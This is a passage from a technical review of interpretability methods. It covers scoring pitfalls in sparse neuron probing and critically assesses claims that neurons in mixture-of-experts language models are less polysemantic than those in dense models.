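A third set of data removes the luck, but the model with more neurons keeps a real advantage because the search has more to choose from. To remove that advantage too, researchers could draw the same number of neurons at random from each model, run the whole search on those, and repeat this for many draws.

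### When most examples are positive

The dependence of F1 on prevalence creates a different problem. If the concept has a prevalence of $p$ in the test set, a probe that answers "yes" to every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.95 if nine tenths of the tokens are positive. A score of 0.95 can therefore mean that a neuron detects the feature very well or that the probe's output doesn't depend on the neuron at all.

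Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive tokens that the probe labels "yes" and the share of negative tokens that it labels "no". Each share uses tokens of only one kind, so changing the ratio of positive to negative tokens doesn't change the expected score. A probe that always answers "yes" gets every positive token right and every negative token wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

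| Probe | F1 at p = 0.1 | F1 at p = 0.5 | F1 at p = 0.9 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Right on 70% of each kind | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Right on 95% of each kind | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When 90% of examples are positive, the probe whose predictions don't depend on its neuron gets a higher F1 than the one that is right 70% of the time.

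Routing in mixture-of-experts models affects F1 scores because it changes the prevalence of positive tokens. If a dataset has 2,500 positive and 2,500 negative tokens, one expert might receive 450 positives and 50 negatives. Prevalence within that expert is 0.9, so always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.95. This high score results from the routing, but it can seem to reflect what a neuron detects. Every dense layer sees all 5,000 tokens, so always answering "yes" there gives an F1 of only 0.67.

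Prevalence, the share of positive examples, also affects how we read baselines. It ranges from 0.11 to 0.50 in the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, and always answering "yes" would average an F1 of about 0.33 over their concepts. Their randomly chosen single neurons scored 0.573, so these neurons seem to carry some information. This may be partly because they probably came from each layer's shortlist of 1,024 neurons rather than the whole layer.

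Gurnee and colleagues weight the classes equally in training, so training doesn't favor positive predictions just because most tokens are positive, but the F1 on the test set still depends on prevalence. They also check their results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when a probe's predictions are unrelated to the labels, and find largely the same pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues use AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence or on the choice of threshold.

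Switching to balanced accuracy can make the best-of-many problem worse. Of 150 test tokens at a prevalence of 0.9, only 15 are negative, so the share of negatives that a probe gets right is very noisy. If no unit carries signal, the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected balanced accuracy of about 0.72, up from 0.63 with balanced tokens. Researchers who use balanced accuracy therefore still need to correct for choosing the best of many candidates.

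### Random labels

A probe could also score well by memorising which words have the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a control task to test for this. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it keeps in every sentence. Each tag is about as common as in the real task. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

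"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested two kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe reached an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising.

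Selectivity can also change which part of a model looks better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer. The same could happen between two architectures if one makes word identity easier to read, because it would score higher on any concept that depends mainly on which word is present.

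A single-neuron probe has only one weight and one constant, so it can't memorise a vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues count this as an advantage of sparse probes. But searching thousands of neurons for the best one adds some capacity, and a few frequent words can make up most of a concept's examples. A neuron that fires only on "the" would detect a large share of English determiners. It would also do well on a control task in which "the" has a positive label, so a control task can show how much of the score on a grammatical concept could come from common words.

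The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents control tasks as a baseline for probe performance. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of control tasks. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words, which makes the task unlike natural language.

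*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its prompting-based probe had an accuracy of 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the study's tests had shown the opposite. The study questions the assumption that a representation can't contain anything useful for a random task, and that the probe alone is therefore responsible for solving it. This objection seems to apply to the ELMo result too, since a representation that identifies the word already provides some of the information needed for the random task.

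For architecture comparisons, a more useful control is to shuffle the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The study therefore uses one control that gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position, and another that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

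In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers could shuffle the labels among the tokens that each expert receives, instead of among the tokens at each position. They would then repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best layer and expert. This shuffling preserves the number of candidates, the number of test tokens and the share of positives within each expert. If 90% of an expert's tokens are positive, a probe that always predicts "yes" would still get an F1 of about 0.95 on the shuffled labels, which would show that a score this high doesn't require information from the neurons. Subtracting the shuffled score from the real one gives an estimate of what the neurons contribute.

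### Random directions and untrained networks

Shuffled labels can't show whether neurons predict a concept better than other directions in the layer, because some concepts affect so much of a layer that almost any direction predicts them. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this with two-word phrases by comparing neurons with randomly mixed activations. They multiplied a layer's activations by a square matrix of random Gaussian numbers, then trained single-coordinate probes on the 100 coordinates with the largest mean difference and kept the best 50, exactly as they did for neurons. They averaged the results over five random matrices. This isn't strictly a rotation, because a Gaussian matrix also stretches the space a little, but it mixes the neurons in much the same way.

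The control keeps the same layer, tokens and number of candidates, and changes only the axes, from neurons to random directions. For example, suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons with equal, independent noise, and a concept raises one of them by 4 standard deviations. That neuron detects the concept very well. A random direction has a weight of about 1/64 on any one neuron, and the best of 4,096 random directions has a weight of about 0.06, so the concept shifts even the best one by only a quarter of a standard deviation. If the concept instead raises every neuron by a tenth of a standard deviation, it shifts the best random direction by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and that direction detects the concept better than any neuron does.

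The fair way to compare two architectures is by how much higher neurons score than random directions in each. Suppose one model scores 0.90 with its neurons and 0.70 with random directions, while another scores 0.95 and 0.90. The second model's neurons score higher, but the first model gives better evidence that concepts line up with neurons because its gap is larger. The gap becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, because neurons have little room to improve on random directions that already score 0.90. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that their easy test, in which probes only had to distinguish a phrase from phrases sharing one of its words, understates how well features align with neurons.

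Gurnee and colleagues also use a weaker version in which they project the activations onto just $k$ random directions. At $k=1$, this compares the best of many neurons with a single random direction. The neuron could do better only because it was chosen from many, so the version with a full set of random directions is fairer.

An untrained network provides a different control. Text is already full of structure, and even random weights preserve some of it, since the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, show how far this can go. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models:

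- the weights from before training began;
- random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, either including the word embeddings or keeping the trained ones;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every word's input vector, as a control that should have nothing to interpret.

A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per autoencoder and used it to identify where the latent fires. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues also cite two contrary results, one from Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers and another on chess models. The trained networks did clearly better in both.

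In random networks, the latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with random networks, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

Those results are for autoencoder latents in the residual stream, so they don't show that single neurons in an untrained network would do well in a sparse probe. But this is an obvious risk for concepts that depend only on the token, such as "this token contains a digit". The risk could also differ by architecture. A router with random weights still assigns experts based on the token's vector, so in early layers it should tend to send the same word to the same experts. Some concepts could then look concentrated in a mixture-of-experts model before training.

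Each architecture needs its own untrained version for comparison, and the increase in score from untrained to trained is more informative than the final score. Developers rarely publish a model's starting weights, but randomly redrawing each weight matrix with its trained mean and variance is a reasonable substitute. It is also a stricter test, because Heap and colleagues found that, by several measures, these redrawn networks were closer to the trained ones than networks with the original starting weights were.

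The controls answer different questions, so passing one says little about the others:

| Control | What it keeps | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The words and their frequencies | The probe can succeed by recognising words |
| Labels shuffled within each layer or expert | Prevalence, test size and number of candidates | The procedure rewards luck or prevalence |
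| Random directions | The layer's information and number of candidates | The concept isn't specific to neurons |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the text | The score doesn't depend on training |

### The probe and its ranking of neurons

Antverg and Belinkov warn that a probe's score depends on its classifier as well as on its ranking of neurons. They traced some of their confusing results to memorisation. Their Gaussian classifier, which assumes that each neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, was often more accurate than their linear classifier, but the linear classifier was more selective when given enough neurons. When it could read only a few neurons, the linear classifier also did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with its own.

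This becomes a problem for architecture comparisons if a method suits one design better. The classifier that assumes normal distributions failed on some attributes, for which few or no informative neurons had normally distributed activations. An activation function can change the shape of these distributions, so a new design might score worse only because its activations don't fit the classifier's assumption. Ranking neurons by mean difference could cause the same problem if the scale of activations varies more across neurons in one design than in the other.

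At $k=1$, researchers can avoid ranking neurons by trying every one on the training tokens. For larger $k$, they can combine each of two ranking methods with each of two classifiers and check whether the same architecture scores higher in all four cases.

Antverg and Belinkov also compared rankings by changing neurons and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the others in probing but did best in this comparison. In one test, they shifted 50 second-layer neurons from this ranking towards the opposite grammatical gender in Spanish, and the model then produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. Setting 50 neurons from the same ranking to zero instead produced no such errors. A method can be mediocre at predicting labels and still find neurons that the model uses, and ablation alone might miss them.

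### One model per design is a sample of one

If a comparison passes all these checks and reports a narrow 95% interval around each model's average, what that interval means still depends on what varied. Herbst and colleagues calculate theirs over concepts, so their intervals describe how much each average might change with a different set of similar concepts in the same models. The intervals don't measure how much it would change if someone retrained the models from different random initial weights.

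Even as statements about concepts, such intervals are often too narrow, because the concepts overlap. The list of Gurnee and colleagues includes "is alive" and "is not alive" as separate concepts, as well as "contains a capital", "starts with a capital" and "all capitals". If $m$ concepts have scores with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of their mean is

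$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 58 concepts and a correlation of only 0.1, the second factor is 2.6, and the 58 concepts provide about as much information as 9 independent ones.

Adding concepts can't fix the problem of training runs at all. If scores vary between runs of the same design with standard deviation $\sigma_{run}$, and researchers train $R$ models of each design, this source alone gives the difference between the designs a standard error of

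$$\sigma_{run}\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\sigma_{run}$ is 0.03. With one model per design, the standard error of the difference between designs is 0.042, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, even if the researchers probed 10,000 concepts. With five models per design, the standard error falls to 0.019, and the same difference would be fairly convincing. A study with one model per design can't estimate $\sigma_{run}$, because it has no second model of the same design to compare each one with. The right unit of analysis for a claim about architectures is therefore the trained model.

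Comparing several published pairs helps to some extent. If there were no real difference between the designs, the chance that five independent pairs would all favour the one chosen in advance is 1 in 32. But pairs with models from the same developer aren't fully independent, since those models may share data and methods. The pairs may also all differ in some other way that favours the same design. If the sparse models are generally newer and trained on more text, that could explain their better results in all five comparisons, and adding a sixth pair of the same kind wouldn't help.

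Small matched models are a better use of a limited budget. Training each of two architectures five times produces ten models, which is feasible at the size of the smallest Pythia. Researchers would test all ten on the same concepts, average the scores within each model, and compare the five averages for one architecture with the five for the other. The result would apply directly only to small models, but researchers could then compare one large pair to see whether the difference is similar in direction and size.

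## Are neurons in mixture-of-experts models less polysemantic than in dense ones?

Herbst and colleagues think they are. They probed twelve language models and found that the best single neuron for a concept consistently scored higher in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, and a later, smaller study supports the finding. But both studies use scoring methods that favour mixture-of-experts models, which may explain much of the gap.

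### What routing changes

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores each of the $N$ experts for the current token and runs only the $N_A$ experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it, which is zero for every expert it didn't pick. Each expert is a small feed-forward layer with its own neurons. In the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, every layer has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons. The router picks 8 of them, so the routing ratio is 0.125, and the other 56 experts do no work on that token.

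Routing could reduce superposition in two ways. It lets a model store more neurons for the same computation per token, which is why Elhage and colleagues expected it to help. It also limits which features can interfere with each other. In a dense layer, any two features with overlapping directions interfere when both are present, but in a routed layer, a feature competes for space only with features that the router sends to the same expert. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, describe this as trading compression for selection.

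They also show that enough experts could remove superposition. Suppose no input contains more than $a$ features. One could build an expert for every set of $a$ features, give it one dimension per feature, and route each input to an expert whose set includes all the input's features. This takes 190 experts for 20 features with at most 2 present, and about 75 million for 100 features with at most 5 present. The models that Herbst and colleagues tested have between 8 and 128 experts per layer, so we can learn little from this construction about how far routing reduces superposition in practice.

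### A toy model with known features

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to see what training produces. The input is a list of invented features, most of them zero at any time. A router chooses the experts, and each expert compresses the list into a few dimensions and is trained to reconstruct it.

In one example, 20 features were each present on 10% of inputs. A dense model with 6 dimensions represented 10 of them, and a routed model with three experts of 2 dimensions each represented 8. In the routed model, features interfered only with others in the same expert.

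The study measures superposition as the number of features per dimension, averaged over experts:

$$\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $W^e$ is the weight matrix of expert $e$, $m$ is the expert's number of dimensions, and $p_e$ is how often the router uses that expert. A fully represented feature adds about 1 to the squared norm $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ and an ignored feature adds 0, so the fraction is roughly the number of represented features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition. In the example, the value is about 1.7 for the dense model and 1.3 for the routed one, if the router uses its three experts equally.

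The main comparison had 100 features and a total of 20 dimensions, arranged in four ways:

| Arrangement | Active experts | Routing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One dense layer of 20 dimensions | – | – |
| 4 experts of 5 dimensions | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts of 2 dimensions | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts of 1 dimension | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense model represented the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts rose, and the routed models tended to stay near 1. But the routed models reconstructed their input less well than the dense model, however rare the features were. Their loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 higher, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

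Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a lower routing ratio leads to less superposition, but the ratio hardly changed in this comparison. The number of experts and their width did change, and width could matter by itself. An expert with one dimension can hold two features by pointing them in opposite directions, but a third would have to point the same way as one of them. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

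The measure is also ambiguous, because the study describes $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average weight after rescaling. The two are the same when one expert is active. When five are active, the probabilities add up to 5 but the rescaled weights add up to 1, so using the weights in the formula would make superposition look five times lower than it is. This wouldn't affect the comparison between the dense model and the one with 4 experts, but it could create a downward trend across the routed models, because they have 1, 2 and 5 active experts.

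A more basic limit is that these toy experts have no nonlinearity on their hidden dimensions. As with the triangle of three features, rotating those dimensions changes nothing, so the experts have no neurons in the strict sense. Chaudhari and colleagues state that by "more monosemantic" they mean less superposition, not features that line up with neurons. Their result supports the idea that routing reduces superposition, but they didn't test whether it makes neurons easier to interpret.

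Mixture-of-experts models still have superposition. Another experiment used 100 models, each with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions. On average, each expert represented about 0.7 features without superposition, and 461 of the 1,000 experts represented none that way. When an expert did represent a feature without superposition, the router had usually learned to send inputs with that feature to that expert. Experts with exactly one such feature received about 10% of all inputs, but 67% of the inputs in which that feature appeared alone.

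### Probing twelve language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in twelve real models, six mixture-of-experts and six dense. They probed for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 properties of LaTeX (such as being in a numerator), 20 properties of program code (such as being in a loop) and 10 simple properties of text (such as containing a digit). For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it.

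In the dense models, they trained probes on every layer with $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, choosing neurons by difference of means. In the mixture-of-experts models, they trained probes on every expert in every layer, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert. For each concept and each $k$, they reported the F1 of the best layer, which for a mixture-of-experts model means the layer with the best single expert.

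The mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense models, and the gap was largest at $k=1$. There the mixture-of-experts models often had near-perfect scores, while the dense models did clearly worse and barely detected some concepts. Herbst and colleagues plot the average scores on an axis from 0.80 to 1.00, so the average gap can't be much larger than 0.2. They also plot four pairs of models concept by concept, and in all four categories of concepts, nearly every concept scored higher in the mixture-of-experts model.

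They matched the models in each pair on active parameters. In two of the four pairs, both models come from the same family: OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-1B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B. The other two pairs are less closely matched. For example, one pairs Mixtral-8x7B with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which comes from a different developer and whose neurons have no gating.

Herbst and colleagues also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense OLMo-7B to check whether the larger total size of the mixture-of-experts models explains the gap. The two have about the same total number of parameters, but the dense model uses about seven times as many per token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher, and Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that routing matters more than capacity.

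The comparison does make total parameters an unlikely explanation. But it doesn't equalise the number of neurons, since OLMoE has about 1,049,000 and OLMo-7B has about 352,000. A search for the best neuron therefore has three times as many to choose from in OLMoE, even with equal parameters. (OLMo-1B has only 131,000.)

In a summary for general readers, Herbst and colleagues say that individual units in mixture-of-experts models "tend to respond to one concept at a time". This claim is stronger than probes for 58 concepts can support, because they provide very little information about most of OLMoE's million or so neurons.

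Herbst and colleagues then studied whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of about 1,100 experts, based on 20 passages in which the expert contributed most to the output. A second step used the description to tell 10 more of the expert's top passages from 10 that belonged to other experts, and most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8. For 30 of OLMoE's experts, the researchers also wrote new prompts to match the descriptions. The router consistently chose the expert on its own prompts and left it out 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts. The 80% is unimpressive, because with 8 of 64 experts active, an expert chosen at random would be left out for 87.5% of tokens. The researchers didn't run the same test on dense layers, so the results don't show that experts are easier to describe than, say, groups of 1,024 neurons from a dense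 layer. The passages also have the same weakness as the top snippets in the SoLU study, because they come from the top of each expert's range.

### Could the scoring produce the gap?

There are far more probes on experts than on dense layers, and each has fewer tokens. The table shows how many experts or layers are compared to find the best one for a concept, and how many test tokens each would have if the router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly.

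| Model | Routing ratio | Neurons per expert or layer | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 14,336 | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 156 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.125 | 2,880 | 768 | 156 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 0.09 | 1,536 | 1,848 | 114 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.06 | 1,536 | 3,055 | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 768 | 6,144 | 78 |
| Six dense models | – | 8,192 to 20,480 | 16 to 36 | 1,250 |

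If tokens were routed evenly, each OLMoE expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens and each Qwen3-30B-A3B expert about 310, with a quarter of those used for testing. The best expert's score therefore depends much more on luck than the best layer's does. If 100 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts and all 36 layers of a dense model each had a neuron that is right 90% of the time, the mixture-of-experts model would score about 5 points higher by luck alone.

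The second problem is prevalence, because the router can send an expert mostly positive tokens. If an expert receives 500 of the 2,500 positive tokens and 25 of the 2,500 negative ones, even a probe on a neuron that never fires can get an F1 of 0.98 by classifying every token as positive.

Searching for the expert with the highest F1 tends to find experts like this one. Such experts probably exist for many of the 58 concepts, because Herbst and colleagues found experts with very narrow roles. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing brackets. Some of the text concepts, such as "contains a digit", depend only on the token, so a router could easily separate them.

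This artefact would produce much the same pattern as monosemantic neurons. Scores would be high at $k=1$ and stay flat as $k$ increases, since the "yes" probe doesn't depend on any neurons, and they would vary little between concepts. The larger gap between the models at $k=1$ doesn't distinguish the explanations either. If the mixture-of-experts scores are near the ceiling at every $k$, for whatever reason, the gap is largest where the dense model scores lowest, which is at $k=1$.

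Herbst and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell whether these problems affected the published scores. They describe one split, with 75% of the filtered tokens for training and 25% for testing. They don't mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering or using a separate set of tokens to choose the best expert. If they did neither, both problems apply.

The paper's code is public, so others could repeat the probes with balanced accuracy, a third set of tokens for selection, and labels shuffled within each expert. As another control, they could train the dense model's probes on exactly the tokens that an expert received. If dense neurons also score near 1 on those tokens, the router's filtering explains the result. If they don't, the evidence that the expert's neurons are less polysemantic is much stronger.

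### Scoring expert neurons on every token

Herbst and colleagues deliberately leave out the other tokens to measure how an expert represents a concept within its own share of the text, after the router has done a first coarse sorting. That is reasonable, but it differs from what the probes measure in a dense model, where each neuron processes all 5,000 tokens.

A fair comparison would score every expert neuron on all the tokens and set its activation to zero wherever the router didn't choose its expert. Zero is the natural value because a neuron that doesn't run contributes nothing to the output. Every probe would then be tested on the same 1,250 tokens, half of them positive, and the way the router sorts tokens would not raise the score of a neuron that never fires.

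The results could depend heavily on whether the probes use only the tokens routed to an expert or all tokens. If a neuron in the expert with 500 positive and 25 negative tokens fires on all 525, its F1 on those tokens is 0.98. On all 5,000 tokens, its precision is still 0.95, but its recall is only 0.2, so its F1 falls to 0.33. If the remaining positive tokens go to four other experts with similar neurons, a probe that reads all five neurons gets back to 0.98. For the same layer, F1 would therefore stay flat as probes read more neurons if they use only routed tokens, but rise steeply if they use all of them.

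A steep curve of this kind wouldn't prove that the neurons are polysemantic, because each of the five neurons fires almost only on the concept, which is split between them as "athlete" can be split into individual sports. Studies should therefore report precision and recall separately. High precision with low recall would suggest that routing divides concepts between experts without mixing them on neurons. Low precision at a realistic prevalence would be evidence against the neurons having one meaning.

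Scoring on all tokens would also let probes combine neurons from different experts in the same layer. The published probes use neurons from only one expert, even at $k=64$, so they would miss a concept that the layer represents across several experts. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that superposition between experts is possible.

### Does sparser routing make neurons cleaner?

Herbst and colleagues also report that the mixture-of-experts models with the lowest routing ratios scored highest. Mixtral-8x7B (ratio 0.25) scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 0.06). They suggest that the industry's move towards using more experts and activating fewer of them is making language models more monosemantic as a side effect.

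The trend is based on six models, and everything that could inflate the scores changes along with the ratio. In the table above, models with lower ratios always have more candidates and fewer test tokens per candidate. Sparser routing also makes it easier for an expert to receive almost only positive tokens. We would therefore expect the same ranking even if the neurons in all six models were equally polysemantic.

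Other properties vary with the ratio. Mixtral's experts each have 14,336 neurons, about 19 times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B's, and its developers trained it on different text. It is also the only model that Herbst and colleagues loaded with 8-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. This could obscure small differences in activation, though it probably matters less than the other differences between the models.

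The plot behind this trend compares the scores of the mixture-of-experts models with one another. It doesn't show whether the amount by which each model outscores its dense counterpart grows as the ratio falls, as the claim of a widening gap requires. Testing the ratio itself would require a series of models with the same experts, data and training that differ only in the number of active experts.

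Two of the six models, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, allow an easier test because they have shared experts, which process every token alongside the experts that the router picks. A shared expert is in effect a small dense layer, trained on the same text and in the same run as the routed experts. Comparing its neurons with those of a routed expert, on all tokens, would remove most of the differences between models. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a shared expert may learn the features that are useful everywhere while the routed experts learn the rare ones.

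### A second study with more tokens

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* fixes some of these problems. It compares OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B with dense models of similar active size (OLMo-2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-13B). The 20 concepts are preferences a user might state, five in each of four groups (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness). The positive tokens come from responses written for one preference, such as a formal style, and the negative tokens from responses for another preference in the same group, such as a casual style.

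This gives about 50,000 tokens per class before routing, 20 times as many as Herbst and colleagues had. The study also uses balanced accuracy, so a probe that always predicts the positive class scores only 0.5. Probes on the mixture-of-experts models again scored higher than probes on the dense ones, including at $k=1$, and the lead was larger in the OLMo and Qwen pairs than in the Mixtral and Llama pair. The prevalence of positive tokens therefore can't fully explain why the mixture-of-experts models scored higher.

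The study still tests each expert only on the tokens routed to it and picks the best one by its score on the test tokens. It acknowledges in its limitations section that this favours mixture-of-experts models, especially at $k=1$. Selecting on the test data inflates the best expert's score, although the study presents this selection as a way to reduce the bias.

In principle, the larger dataset reduces the inflation. If none of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts carried any information about a concept, the best would still reach an accuracy of about 0.71 with the number of tokens that Herbst and colleagues used, and about 0.55 with 100,000 tokens. That estimate assumes the tokens are independent, but they come from 100 queries per concept, with up to 1,024 tokens per response, and tokens from one response share its topic as well as its label. A neuron that responds to cookery could seem to detect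 a formal style if several of the formal responses happen to be recipes. The risk is greater if tokens from the same response appear in both training and testing. The best accuracy expected by chance is therefore probably between 0.55 and 0.71.

The concepts are also poorly suited to single neurons. A formal response contains many words that would be just as likely in a casual one, so even a perfect formality neuron would misclassify many tokens. According to the study, this lowers the scores of all models. It also makes differences between models harder to interpret, because a neuron could score slightly higher by tracking length, punctuation or topic.

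As a second measure, the study uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared set of latents. Here the two models are the original and a version fine-tuned for personalisation. For each latent that belongs mainly to the fine-tuned version, the study divides the latent's contribution to reconstructing the original's activations by its contribution to reconstructing the fine-tuned version's. A ratio near zero means that fine-tuning added something the original lacked.

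The ratio was lower for the mixture-of-experts models in the OLMo and Qwen families, but higher for Mixtral than for Llama-2-13B. According to the study, the measure is only suitable for comparisons within a family, which leaves only the OLMo and Qwen pairs. Poor reconstruction might also have contributed to Mixtral's higher ratio, since the crosscoder explained 65% of the variance in its activations, compared with 74% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 80% for OLMoE. The ratio measures how separate the effects of fine-tuning are from the rest of the model, so a model with a low ratio could still have highly polysemantic neurons.

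Crosscoders can also produce artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that many latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version resulted from the L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder. The personalisation study instead uses BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active per batch. According to the study, this reduces such artefacts but may not remove them.

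### Two models trained on the same text

In all the comparisons so far, the two language models may differ in their training data. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) avoids this by training a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, code and simple stories. Both models saw the data twice, and both have five layers and the same number of active parameters. A crosscoder trained on the outputs of the third layer of both models explained about 87% of the variance.

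The latents were sorted by the size of the output vector that the crosscoder learned for each model. A latent with a much larger vector for one model counts as specific to that model.

| Latents | Number | Share | How often they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 | 4% | More often than shared latents |
| Dense only | 3,226 | 14% | Less often than shared latents |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | – |

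The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The smaller number of features fits the toy models, where routed networks also represented fewer features than dense ones. A layer with fewer features to represent has less need for superposition. The claim that the features are more specialised is harder to reconcile with the last column, because latents that fire more often would normally be broader. The researchers haven't examined what the latents respond to, and they name this as the next step.

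The counts are also uncertain. With an ordinary crosscoder, many latents counted as shared even though their output vectors for the two models pointed in unrelated directions. The researchers reduced this problem by designating some latents as shared in advance, but the two vectors of the remaining "shared" latents still had little similarity, and some pointed in opposite directions. The latents also didn't separate clearly into three groups, so the counts depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Because the crosscoder reads the layer's output, it can't show how features are arranged on the neurons inside the experts.

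The models are more useful than the crosscoder for studying polysemanticity because they share the same training text and active size, and are small enough to train several times from different starting weights. Running sparse probes on them, with every neuron scored on every token, would take far less computation than any of the comparisons between published models and would remove most of the confounders in those comparisons.

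## What is known about model size, activation functions and designs built for interpretability?

Design choices other than routing might also change how many features share a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study one of them, model size. Researchers have mostly used other measures to study activation functions and designs built for interpretability, and some of those measures don't score neurons.

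### Seven sizes of the same model

Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They lowered $k$ from 256 to 1 by adaptive thresholding, took the best layer in each model, and averaged the scores within each group of concepts. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to predict a concept well, but the groups differed:

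| Concepts | What happened as models grew |
|---|---|
| Programming languages, facts about people | Fewer neurons carried the concept |
| Parts of speech, two-word phrases | Hardly anything changed |
| Some of the simplest properties of the text | The smallest models used the fewest neurons |

One of the two proposed causes comes from the quantization model of scaling (Michaud and colleagues, 2023), in which models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger models learn more of them. Parts of speech help with almost every sentence, so on this account even the smallest Pythia model has learned them, and extra neurons change little. Facts about people come later in the order and get their own neurons only in larger models.

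The second cause, neuron splitting, has the opposite effect. A larger model can replace one broad neuron with several narrower ones, as in the earlier example of words in capital letters. If half of the words in capitals are abbreviations, a neuron that perfectly detects only those abbreviations has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67 on "all capitals", while the small model's broad neuron has an F1 of 1.0. On a probe for abbreviations in capitals, the narrow neuron scores higher, because the broad neuron also fires on the other half of the words in capitals.

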